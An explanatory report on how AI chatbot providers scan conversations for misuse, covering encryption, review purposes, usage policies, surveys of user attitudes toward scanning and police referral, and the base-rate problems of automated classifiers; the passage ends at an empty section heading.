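# Scanning AI conversations for misuse: what providers do and what users accept

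## What a provider can see and why it looks

Misuse scanning means checking conversations with AI chatbots for breaches of the provider's rules or signs of planned harm. The provider is the company that runs the AI model and receives the conversation, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude or Google for Gemini. Software first flags conversations, and employees or contractors read some of them. A check may lead to no action, a warning, a closed account or, in a small number of cases, a report to the police.

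*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. It also found that 24% use one every day. ChatGPT is the most popular, used by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. People most often use chatbots to look things up, but 20% have sought medical advice from one and 10% emotional support, so scanning software processes symptoms and private troubles as well as office work. Some 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology outlet 404 Media, says ChatGPT has more than 900 million users worldwide.

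### From the screen to the server

When someone types a question into ChatGPT on a phone in a café, the app encrypts the message before sending it, using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects online banking. The café's router and the internet company pass along data that they cannot read. OpenAI's servers then decrypt the message, because the model needs the words themselves to work out a reply. The reply travels back under the same protection. Web applications generally work this way. *What is end-to-end encryption (E2EE)?*, an explainer from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, notes that TLS runs between a user and a server, and that the server often needs the readable data for the application to function.

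Encryption in transit keeps out eavesdroppers along the route, but the company that receives the conversation can still read it. *Communicating With Others* (2024), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, contrasts this with end-to-end encryption, under which only the endpoints can decrypt the messages. Signal and WhatsApp can offer end-to-end encryption because they only carry messages between people, whereas a chatbot company runs the system the user is talking to and so is itself an endpoint.

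Providers also encrypt conversations "at rest", meaning in storage. This protects the data if someone steals the disks, but the company can still open its own files. On a help page about its consumer products, Anthropic tells users that it encrypts their data in transit and in storage, and that designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read conversations where they need to enforce the company's rules. These statements are compatible because "encrypted" does not mean "unreadable to Anthropic".

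A provider that comes across a threat may have a good idea of who wrote it and roughly where that person is. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, and any files, images or recordings the user uploads. The user's browser or device also automatically sends its internet address, which OpenAI uses to work out a general location.

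### Reasons for opening a conversation

Checking for misuse is one of several reasons a provider may have software or a person examine a conversation. OpenAI says on its consumer data help page that staff and outside contractors may look at what users have written for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model. Software may also process conversations for training and advertising without anyone reading them.

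| Purpose | What happens | Can a consumer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse scanning | Software looks for breaches of the rules, and reviewers read some conversations | No |
| Training | Later models learn from the conversations | Yes, in the settings |
| Quality review | Reviewers rate the chatbot's answers and suggest better ones | Yes, in the settings |
| Support | Staff look into a fault or a user's question | No general switch, though it often starts with the user's own request |
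| Advertising | Software chooses ads to suit the user | Where ads exist, the user can limit personalisation |
| Legal demands | The provider hands over records that a court or another authority has required | No |

Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. All five providers can have people read consumer conversations, and all five train on those conversations unless the user opts out. They differ more over advertising. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads for American adults on its Free and Go plans, with personalisation on by default. If the user has also turned on ChatGPT's memory, past conversations help determine which ads appear. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy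 Policy* repeats a commitment to keep Claude ad-free.

Public arguments about chatbot privacy often confuse these purposes, and people then choose the wrong remedy. Cox revealed that hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations to improve the answers, which is quality review. A reader alarmed by this could opt out of model improvement but would still be subject to misuse scanning. Google explains this distinction unusually clearly. If Gemini users turn off the Keep Activity setting, reviewers no longer read their future chats to improve Google's services (unless the user sends feedback), but Google still uses the chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

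The purposes also overlap. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation, the company may use it to enforce its rules, improve its internal safety models and conduct safety research, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. So even if a user has refused to let Anthropic train Claude on their conversations, a flagged conversation may still help train the scanning software.

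To a user, a legal demand looks much like a police referral. With a court order, someone outside the company has decided that it should hand over the records, whereas in a referral the provider decides on its own to give someone's details and conversations to the police. A single clause of OpenAI's privacy policy covers both, allowing disclosure to government authorities where the law requires it and also where OpenAI determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

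### What counts as misuse

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* agree on the most serious categories of misuse. Both companies forbid using their models for violence and terrorism, and for developing conventional, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both also forbid child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material. OpenAI commits to reporting it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, and Anthropic commits to reporting it to "relevant authorities".

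Anthropic's list of cyberattacks is more detailed than OpenAI's. It covers break-ins, attacks that knock a service offline, and malicious software such as ransomware. Fraud includes scams, phishing and forged documents. Anthropic's rules on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, cover networks of fake personas and news outlets, and automated calls to voters that hide the fact that they are artificial. OpenAI bans foreign and domestic election interference, and goes further by banning political campaigning itself.

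Both lists extend well beyond these dangers. OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty and real-money gambling, and Anthropic prohibits erotic chat. Both restrict the use of their models' output to train other AI models, at least partly for commercial reasons. Preventing a bombing is a strong reason to look for people designing bombs, but it doesn't justify looking for ghostwritten essays, so a provider that scanned for violations of its entire rulebook would need another justification for the milder rules. Neither policy separates the rules the company actively scans for violations of from those it only reserves the right to enforce.

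Some rules also depend on facts that the conversation may not contain. Anthropic allows people to look for weaknesses in a computer system only with the owner's permission, but a request can read the same whether or not they have it. Security researchers can apply for looser safeguards for this kind of work through Anthropic's verification programme.

### From the first check to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes in some detail how the company handles a suspicious conversation. Automated tools screen it first. These include classifiers, which score how likely a text is to belong to a category such as threats of violence. OpenAI also uses blocklists, AI models that reason about the content, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. When one of these tools finds something, it flags the conversation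 or account for further attention.

Trained staff then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the case, escalate it for closer study, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or might commit violence.

Providers can penalize users who break the rules. Anthropic lists warnings, slower or limited access, suspension and termination. OpenAI bans users for serious breaches, closes their other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI's staff investigate a limited number of cases further. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

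The company stores conversations throughout these stages, since a reviewer can only read what it has kept. A user's deletion request does not always remove a conversation. OpenAI, for example, may keep content that led to a ban.

A chatbot's refusal to answer is different from a flag. Models learn in training to decline certain requests, and separate safeguards can block an answer while the model is producing it. Anthropic tells users that such a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy.

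### A novelist and a poisoner

Two hypothetical users show why it is hard to sort misuse from legitimate use. A novelist writing about a country-house murder asks a chatbot which poisons a village doctor in the 1930s might have mistaken for heart failure, how soon the victim would fall ill, and whether a post-mortem would have found anything. A man who wants to kill his uncle asks the same questions and says they are for a novel.

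A poisoner's first conversation may match a novelist's word for word, in which case no classifier can separate them on the text alone. Later messages may help. OpenAI observes that a message can look harmless by itself while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. The poisoner might return to ask about the heart tablets his uncle takes, or how to buy a chemical without leaving a record, while the novelist might return with another chapter.

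But a provider that follows both users for longer also reads more of an unpublished book. The messages that would clear the novelist are as private as those that would expose the poisoner, and a provider that looks for either must be ready to read both. This problem is worse with chatbots than it was with search engines. Christakis writes, "A search query reveals a topic. A chatbot conversation reveals a life." Chatbot conversations reveal more because people write so much more in them.

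The provider must also decide how much suspicion is enough for a flag. A low threshold catches the poisoner but also produces a false positive by flagging the novelist's harmless conversation as misuse. Raising the threshold enough to spare her would mean missing him. Error rates vary with the classifier and the kind of misuse, but people with innocent reasons to ask about poison, such as nurses, parents of toddlers and mystery readers, surely far outnumber murderers, so most of the intrusion will fall on innocent people. The provider has to weigh that intrusion against the uncle's life.

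Refusing to give the dangerous details would protect him to some extent without anyone reading the conversation, and OpenAI trains its models to leave out operational instructions while still discussing violence in general terms. But a refusal doesn't alert anyone, and the nephew can rephrase the question or search elsewhere. This is the best argument for looking at conversations as well as limiting the answers.

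The threshold for flagging a conversation should depend on what happens to the user next. It can be low if a flag only triggers a second automated check, because a novelist flagged by mistake loses very little. The provider needs much better evidence before it lets a stranger read her drafts, closes her account or reports her to the police.

### Consumer and business accounts

A consumer account is an individual's free or paid subscription. A business account is access under a company contract or through a programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send text to the model and receive replies. The two differ in their contract terms. OpenAI (2026) commits not to train on business customers' data by default, and gives organisations on some plans control over how long it keeps the data. It promises both groups encryption in transit and at rest (OpenAI, *Security & privacy*).

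The rules on misuse apply to both kinds of account. Anthropic's policy covers individual subscribers, software developers, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and people who use products built on it. But a provider can't check all accounts equally well. Some business customers have zero data retention, so the provider does not store prompts and answers after replying. Others use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, and subject to a further clause in them, the technology gives Anthropic no access to what these customers send or receive.

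OpenAI warns in its privacy policy that the administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to see what staff have written, so a worker may gain some privacy from the provider but lose some to the employer. When people use a chatbot on a shop's or an insurer's website, the shop or insurer has the contract with the AI provider. Anthropic requires businesses that offer Claude to the public to disclose that it is an AI, but they don't have to say whose, so customers may not know which provider's rules apply to their conversations.

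## Finding out what users accept

Surveys of how much misuse scanning people will tolerate can support very different policies. In one survey, American ChatGPT users disapproved, on average, of passing their conversations to outsiders, even when the stated purpose was fighting terrorism. But about three-quarters of Canadians polled a month after a mass shooting said chatbot companies should have to report users to the authorities. These results are easier to reconcile once we know what each group thought it was judging.

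### Contextual integrity

Academic work on this question relies on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, people always share information within some social setting, such as a clinic, a bank or a friendship, and each setting has norms about who may share what with whom. Sharing that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information wasn't secret. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to tell the liver specialist, but would be appalled if the doctor told an employer.

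The theory describes any flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information moves. For example, it may move in confidence, with consent or because a law requires it. Changing any of the five elements creates a different flow, which needs its own justification.

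Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, follow a chatbot conversation through such changes. The user writes to the model to get an answer. When screening software checks the conversation, the text stays inside the company, but the purpose changes from answering the user to looking for danger. Human review adds a reader. A police referral adds a new recipient, who may also get the user's account details. If prosecutors later use the conversation in court, the purpose changes again, from preventing harm to punishing it. Cheon and colleagues compare every stage with the original conversation, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

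They begin from the principle that a company should use conversations only to reply, and must justify any other use. They accept screening and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards, and they set much stricter conditions for telling the police. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice and not a norm they have observed among users, so finding out what users expect requires asking them.

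### An experiment with ChatGPT users

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues based an experiment on the theory. They recruited 300 American adults who used ChatGPT and showed each of them 30 short scenarios about their own conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, the conversations concerned, the user's consent or knowledge, anonymisation, and the removal of identifying details. One respondent might read that an insurance company in the European Union had received their conversations about health to personalise advertising, and that nobody had told them about it. Because the details varied independently, some combinations were odd, and a scenario could involve a charitable foundation in China using the conversations to fight terrorism.

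After each scenario, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this use of their data was and how much it would concern them. This produced 9,000 judgements on each scale. Because every detail appears alongside many combinations of the others, a statistical model can estimate how much each one affects the ratings on its own.

Respondents found sharing less appropriate without safeguards, such as when they had not known their data was being collected, when the conversations were not anonymous, or when identifying details remained. The table starts with the best-protected case in the model, in which a US hospital receives all of someone's conversations to improve the experience of using AI, and then removes the safeguards one at a time.

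| Scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User consented in advance, data anonymised, identifying details removed | 41.4 | 62.4 |
| As above, but nobody told the user | 37.2 | 64.8 |
| As above, and the data is not anonymised | 35.9 | 65.9 |
| As above, and identifying details remain | 33.8 | 68.2 |

Even with every safeguard in place, the average appropriateness rating was below 50, the neutral point. Removing all the safeguards lowered it by about 7.5 points, far less than the variation between individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of 31. Many individual ratings must therefore have been well above neutral. Anonymisation had the weakest effect of the three safeguards, and its effect on concern narrowly missed statistical significance.

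Tran and colleagues' estimates suggest that notice accounted for most of the effect on how appropriate respondents found the collection, although the paper emphasises consent. Respondents who read that they had been informed of the collection rated it only 0.37 points less appropriate than those who read that they had been asked for permission, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is useful to a provider, which can tell every user that it scans for misuse but cannot sensibly let a would-be poisoner decline.

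The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference. Sharing with a government agency scored a quarter of a point below sharing with a hospital. Sharing to fight terrorism scored 1.4 points below sharing to improve the user experience, which is within the margin of error. Given the standard error of 1.1 points, it is unlikely that mentioning terrorism made sharing even one point more acceptable on average.

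People may care more about who gets their conversations, and why, than the ratings suggest. Every scenario gave its details in the same order, with the recipient, country and purpose in the first sentence and the three safeguards in the last three, so the details that moved the ratings were the ones respondents had read most recently. In a pilot, the researchers made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario, but they dropped the rule because it noticeably lengthened the survey and annoyed participants. This suggests that many people were reading very fast. Someone skimming 30 nearly identical paragraphs may well have come to rely on how each one ended. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that users may draw distinctions that their design did not capture.

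The appropriateness figures for the recipient's country are also misprinted in the published results. They are copies of the figures for two of the recipients, so readers cannot check the statement that the country made no difference on that scale.

For a provider, a bigger limitation is that none of the scenarios describes misuse scanning. In all of them, somebody has shared the user's conversations with an outsider. No respondent judged a case in which OpenAI's own software scored a conversation for signs of violence, or an OpenAI employee read a flagged conversation. In Cheon and colleagues' terms, the experiment provides evidence about referral but very little evidence about detection or review.

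It is indirect evidence even about referral. The scenarios involved conversations about work, personal relationships, health, or legal and ethical guidance, or everything the user had written. Nothing in them gave a reason to suspect the user. A government agency collecting an innocent person's conversations about their health to fight terrorism is closer to bulk surveillance than to a report about someone who has threatened to shoot people. The low ratings are good evidence that users object to such collection.

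### What Canadians told a pollster

For *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), the Angus Reid Institute, a Canadian non-profit, asked 4,005 adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics with a chatbot. The institute ran the survey online from 11 to 17 March 2026, the month after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspected perpetrator seven months before the shooting without alerting the police.

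Some 32% wanted a duty to report even "potentially illegal" activity, 45% wanted one only for illegal activity, and 9% wanted none. The remaining 15% were unsure. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

| Group | Report even if potentially illegal | Report only if illegal | No duty to report | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–34 | 17% | 47% | 14% | 21% |
| Men 35–54 | 21% | 46% | 19% | 14% |
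| Men 55 and over | 43% | 40% | 7% | 10% |
| Women 18–34 | 25% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Women 35–54 | 29% | 47% | 6% | 18% |
| Women 55 and over | 46% | 41% | 2% | 11% |

Support for the broadest duty to report varied more by age than by sex. People over 55 were roughly twice as likely as those under 35 to favour it, while the gap between men and women of the same age was never more than eight points. Men and women differed more in how often they rejected any duty to report. Among people aged 35 to 54, 19% of men did so, compared with 6% of women. The institute's release gives no American figure for the question about reporting, but it does compare support for banning social media for children, where Canadians and Americans were within three points of each other.

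The two "yes" answers total 77%, a number supporters of mandatory reporting will naturally quote, but they differ widely on what companies should have to report. The 45% who chose the narrower duty want companies to report what *is* illegal, and a provider seldom knows that. It has only a flag, a reviewer's impression, and perhaps a few earlier conversations to go on. A duty triggered by suspicion looks more like the broader option, which 32% chose.

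"Illegal" could also mean anything from a planned murder to a fake ID or a question about growing cannabis, though discussing a crime is usually lawful. What is illegal also varies from place to place. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, nine participants worried about government access to their conversations, including those about abortion. They feared that a keyword or their location could lead a chatbot to flag them as criminals. A rule requiring companies to report anything "potentially illegal" would give those women good reason to worry, and few of the Canadians who favoured it were probably thinking of them.

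Support for reporting may depend more on how serious the harm is than on how sure the company is. El Shennawy (2026), in *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence*, reported on a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. Of those who responded, 77% backed a legal duty for chatbot companies to report *suspected* imminent violence, 10% opposed it and 13% were unsure. But these were readers of one publication who chose to answer, and the article gives no sample size, so the 77% can't be taken to represent Canadians in general, and it matches the Angus Reid total only by coincidence.

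### Why the answers differ

Some of the difference between the two main surveys comes from the form of the questions. Tran and colleagues asked respondents to judge something that had supposedly already happened to them. The Angus Reid Institute asked for a general rule about people who were discussing crimes, and did not mention how a company would find out about them. A company can only report what it finds, so a duty to report achieves little unless the company also scans the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. The question didn't prompt respondents to consider this, though some may have.

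The shooting presumably affected the answers too. The institute's question referred to "situations like this", and respondents in March 2026 had a recent and horrifying example of a company that kept quiet. The size of the effect is unclear because the institute gives no figure from before the shooting.

An earlier Canadian survey asked mainly about young people's use of chatbots. For *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy surveyed 1,454 people in November and December 2025. Of these, 79% were concerned about privacy and data collection, and 80% supported limits on data. Asked who is primarily responsible when a young person comes to harm, 56% chose AI companies and 12% chose parents.

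Before the shooting, many Canadians already wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm and to collect less data, even though a company that keeps less data will find it harder to notice danger. In August 2025, 85% of the 1,518 Canadians polled by Leger also thought governments should regulate AI tools, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI*. In May 2026, 68% said governments must regulate AI heavily even if it slows development, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026). The polls' wording differs too much to show a trend, but Canadians clearly wanted rules for AI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The shooting may have shifted that demand towards rules on reporting users.

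Another possible explanation is that Tran and colleagues surveyed users, while the Canadian poll covered the general public. People who never use chatbots give up nothing by saying that other people's conversations should be reported. About half of US adults still did not use chatbots in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

The age pattern fits this explanation. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that well over a third of American internet users under 50 use AI for personal or social purposes, which range from entertainment to discussing their feelings, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over. If Canada is similar, the Canadians who most favour reporting have the fewest intimate conversations to keep private. But this can only be part of the explanation. Among Canadian men aged 18 to 34,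 the group least inclined towards reporting, 64% still favoured a legal duty of some kind, and many of them must use chatbots.

The most convincing explanation is that the two surveys made people picture different users. Tran and colleagues asked respondents about "your" conversations, and respondents knew they were harmless. The Canadians were thinking of a stranger, probably a dangerous one. Someone can consistently want a killer's conversations reported and their own left alone. The Logic's readers seem to have had similarly mixed feelings. While 77% of them supported mandatory reports of suspected violence, fewer than 1% said they "greatly" trusted large technology companies to safeguard their personal information, and one reader worried about what the companies would count as an imminent threat. To confirm this explanation, a researcher would have to ask one group about their own conversations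 and another group the same question about a stranger's, which none of these surveys did.

If the explanation is right, providers are in an awkward position when they flag innocent people. A novelist whose questions about poison trigger a flag is an ordinary user with all the objections that Tran and colleagues recorded, but the provider treats her like the suspect in the Canadian poll. People who endorse reporting in the abstract have not said how many such mistakes they would accept.

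### What people know

People's opinions about scanning would be more informative if they knew it happened. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), which covered 1,944 American adults that June, 43% knew none of six basic facts about how AI companies handle conversations. One of the six was that employees can review conversations, so at least 43% didn't know this. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI conversations. Even among self-described active AI users, about a third knew none of the facts.

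DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and runs Duck.ai, a chatbot service that competes with those it asked about. The write-up of the survey ends by recommending Duck.ai. The company disclosed that it used an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region and did not weight the results. PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, noticed some loose wording. In its summary, DuckDuckGo says that 43% of parents who use AI have told it something they never shared with another person, but the more detailed account mentions only doctors, therapists, close friends, parents and children. The awareness figures are harder to exaggerate in this way, but DuckDuckGo still chose which six facts to ask about.

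In the same survey, only 14% of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 39% did not trust them at all. The share with no trust in the US government was higher, at 48%. Police referral therefore moves a conversation from an organisation that people distrust to one that they may distrust more.

*From Awareness to Practice*, an independent academic study by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, found similar ignorance in a smaller and less representative group. It surveyed 267 American users recruited through social media and friends. About 60% were under 35, and most had a degree. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 2.3 for how well informed they felt about privacy measures and 2.0 for their confidence that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly. The wider public is unlikely to feel better informed than this young and highly educated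 sample.

People who use chatbots for personal matters are divided over whether their conversations are private. In the Elon University survey, which Rainie and Husser (2026) directed, the polling firm YouGov questioned 1,000 such Americans in May 2026. Some 31% trusted completely or quite a lot that their conversations were private and confidential, while 22% did not trust this at all. Among heavy users, 47% had this trust, compared with 8% of light users. Heavy users, who have told chatbots the most, are therefore the most likely to be shocked when they learn about human review.

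It isn't clear whether trusting chatbots leads people to use them more, or whether frequent use without any visible consequence makes people feel safe. Either way, a provider that surveys its most active customers will hear from an unusually trusting group, and some of that trust may be based on mistaken beliefs.

### Worried, but still typing

People who say they worry about chatbot privacy still confide in chatbots. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails and below phone calls. On average, respondents disagreed that their conversations would stay private. But 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% had asked about their finances, and 27% had used it for mental health support.

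In the survey by Gumusel and colleagues, 70% were reluctant to share medical information with a chatbot, yet 47% in the other study had sought health advice. People may not think of a question about a rash as "medical information". They might also ask on behalf of someone else, or feel that leaving out their name makes it safe.

Chatbot use has also kept growing among Americans in general, although most expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Barrie 360 reported that 83% of the people in Leger's Canadian poll had privacy concerns about AI tools and 75% rated the tools they used as excellent or good.

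One explanation is that chatbots are useful and the benefit is immediate. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe that it cared about them or shared their feelings. They told it highly sensitive things anyway, because its replies addressed the details of their situation and gave them useful help. As chatbots become more helpful, their users will write more, whatever they think of the company's privacy practices.

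Others confide in chatbots because it seems to have no consequences. Of the Elon University respondents, 39% had told AI something they would not tell other people. One of them described it as a place to express suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". That person could well stop confiding in AI after learning that software checks the conversation and that a stranger might read it. The survey did not measure how many respondents would stop.

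The closest evidence comes from a weak source. *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* (Martin, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people by Exploding Topics, a website owned by the marketing software company Semrush. The article does not describe how Exploding Topics found its respondents, and it advertises Semrush's AI products. After learning that some AI tools had exposed users' prompts to the public or to website owners, 66% of AI users expected to keep using AI as much or almost as much as before, although some of them would be more careful. Another 19% would probably use it less often, and 9% would cut down significantly or stop.

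The question was about accidental or poorly explained exposure, so the 66% doesn't measure approval of misuse scanning, and respondents were only predicting their own behavior. The result does suggest that a provider that discloses an unwelcome practice will keep most of its customers. Providers therefore have one less commercial excuse for staying vague, but they also can't treat low cancellation rates as a sign that people approve.

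People can also keep using a service but change what they type. In Martin's figures, 56% of AI users had held back sensitive details at least once. Oddly, those who assumed their conversations were private were much more likely to have done so repeatedly (50%) than those who suspected companies might save or review them (20%). Perhaps people who censor themselves feel that whatever they still share is safe, while those who suspect review may have resigned themselves to it. The study of women's reproductive health questions found similar resignation among participants with fewer concerns, along with more practical reasons, such as living in a state without restrictive laws.

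Users can also respond by changing their settings. In the survey by Gumusel and colleagues, 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after using a chatbot, but none of those settings would exempt them from misuse scanning.

Continued use is poor evidence that users consent to scanning, because it looks the same to the provider whatever the user's reasons. A person who keeps using ChatGPT may approve of scanning, may never have heard of it, or may dislike it but have decided that help with a difficult letter is worth the intrusion.

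### Software or a stranger

None of these surveys asked people to compare screening by software with reading by a person, which is the first choice a provider has to make. Exploding Topics came closest when it asked AI users about their worries. Data breaches ranked first, at 63%, followed by the sale of personal data, at 61%. Staff review ranked below both, and also below government access and the exposure of prompts.

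That order makes sense under contextual integrity, since a breach, a sale or a government request sends the conversation to somebody outside the company, while staff review keeps it inside. It fits less well with Tran and colleagues' finding that the recipient made no difference. Exploding Topics also discloses little about its sample, so its ranking is weak evidence. And a low ranking doesn't show that people find staff review acceptable, since they may just fear other things more.

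A provider could get better evidence fairly cheaply by adapting the method of Tran and colleagues to its own decisions. The scenarios would vary who or what examines the conversation (a classifier, an employee or an outside contractor), the suspected misuse (from cheating on an essay to planning a murder) and the outcome (from no action to a police referral). Half of the respondents would judge the treatment of their own conversations and half the treatment of a stranger's, to test whether people do hold the two to different standards. The order of the details should change from one scenario to the next, so that respondents don't focus only on whatever comes last. Thirty scenarios per person is probably too many.

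Respondents would also need to know how often the system makes mistakes. When asked about reporting dangerous users, they may assume that the users really are dangerous. If they were told that nine of every ten flagged conversations had turned out to be harmless, fewer might support reading or reporting them, and the provider would learn roughly how many false positives people will accept to catch one real threat.

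## Screening every conversation by machine

Software does the first round of misuse scanning because there are more messages than people could usefully review. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on one of Anthropic's tools, puts the traffic at millions of messages a day. Almost all of them are harmless, which causes most of the problems with automated screening.

### The tools

Hash matching, the simplest of the tools that OpenAI listed in April 2026, compares a file's fingerprint, or hash, with those of known illegal files. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps one of the main lists of these hashes. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 it had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

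OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) names the company's child safety team and Thorn, a non-profit that builds child protection software, as the sources for its matching. OpenAI has also told a US senator that it checks all image uploads against the hashes from Take It Down, with exemptions only for customers who meet stringent requirements. Take It Down is an NCMEC service for people who fear that explicit pictures taken of them before they turned 18 are circulating online. A match is strong evidence, but matching cannot detect a new image or assess a written question about poison.

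Blocklists apply the same idea to other known items, such as words or web addresses. OpenAI takes some of its lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child sexual abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Checking text against a list takes little computing power but ignores context, even though a forbidden word may come from an abuser, a victim or a journalist. The women who worried that a keyword could mark them as criminals for asking about abortion were imagining this kind of screening.

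Classifiers can handle material that nobody has seen before. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how developers make them. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns what the unsafe ones have in common, without being trained on the policy itself. It is fast and costs little to run, but if the policy changes, the developers have to retrain it, often after collecting new examples. For pictures, OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn that looks for abuse images not yet on any list.

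A reasoning model reads the written policy together with the conversation, works out how the rules apply, and gives a decision with its reasons. The company can change what the model looks for by rewriting the rules, and reviewers can check its reasons, which they can't do with a bare score. But reasoning takes a lot of computing power. At OpenAI, which calls its internal version Safety Reasoner, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

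OpenAI therefore combines the methods. On biology and self-harm, a small classifier first picks out anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner examines only that, sometimes after the user has received a reply to avoid delaying it. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the version of its reasoning tool that it gives away.

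### Why most flags are wrong

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a company screens one million conversations, and ten of them contain real plans to kill someone. Its classifier catches 90% of the real plans and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations.

The classifier flags nine of the ten plans. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 conversations, or about 1,000. Only nine of the roughly 1,009 flags are correct, which is less than 1%.

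As a formula, the share of flags that are right is

*rd* / (*rd* + *hf*)

where *r* is the number of real plans, *d* the share of them that the classifier catches, *h* the number of harmless conversations and *f* the share of those that it wrongly flags. Because *h* is about 100,000 times as large as *r*, better detection hardly helps. If the classifier caught all ten plans, its flags would still be right less than 1% of the time.

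The provider can raise the threshold, so that a conversation needs a higher score to trigger a flag. The table assumes some plausible effects.

| Threshold | Real plans caught | Real plans missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Higher (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 6 | 4 | about 100 | 6% |
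| Highest (catches 30%, wrongly flags 0.001%) | 3 | 7 | about 10 | 23% |

At the highest threshold, reviewers read only about 13 conversations, and nearly a quarter of those come from people planning a murder. But the classifier misses seven of the ten people who are planning one. To catch nine of the ten with half of the flags correct, the company would need a classifier that wrongly flagged only about one harmless conversation in 111,000.

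A second automated check may help more than a higher threshold. Suppose a reasoning model examines the 1,009 flagged conversations, keeps eight of the nine real plans and clears 95% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive eight real plans and about 50 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in seven would be right. This only works if the two programs make different mistakes. A novelist's question about poison that misleads the classifier may well mislead the reasoning model too, since both read the same words.

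Test scores can hide how often a model's flags would be wrong in ordinary use. In a technical report, OpenAI gave its specialised screening models F1 scores of between 79% and 83% on two public collections of messages. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful messages caught. Harmful messages are far more common in such collections than murder plots are in ordinary conversations, so a model with the same score could be wrong nearly every time it flagged a plot.

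Common kinds of misuse are much easier to screen for. If 1% of the million conversations broke a rule, such as the one against academic cheating, the original classifier would produce 9,000 true flags and 990 false ones. Screening is therefore more reliable for common misuse, which is often minor, than for rare violence, which is the best reason to screen.

### Judging a user over time

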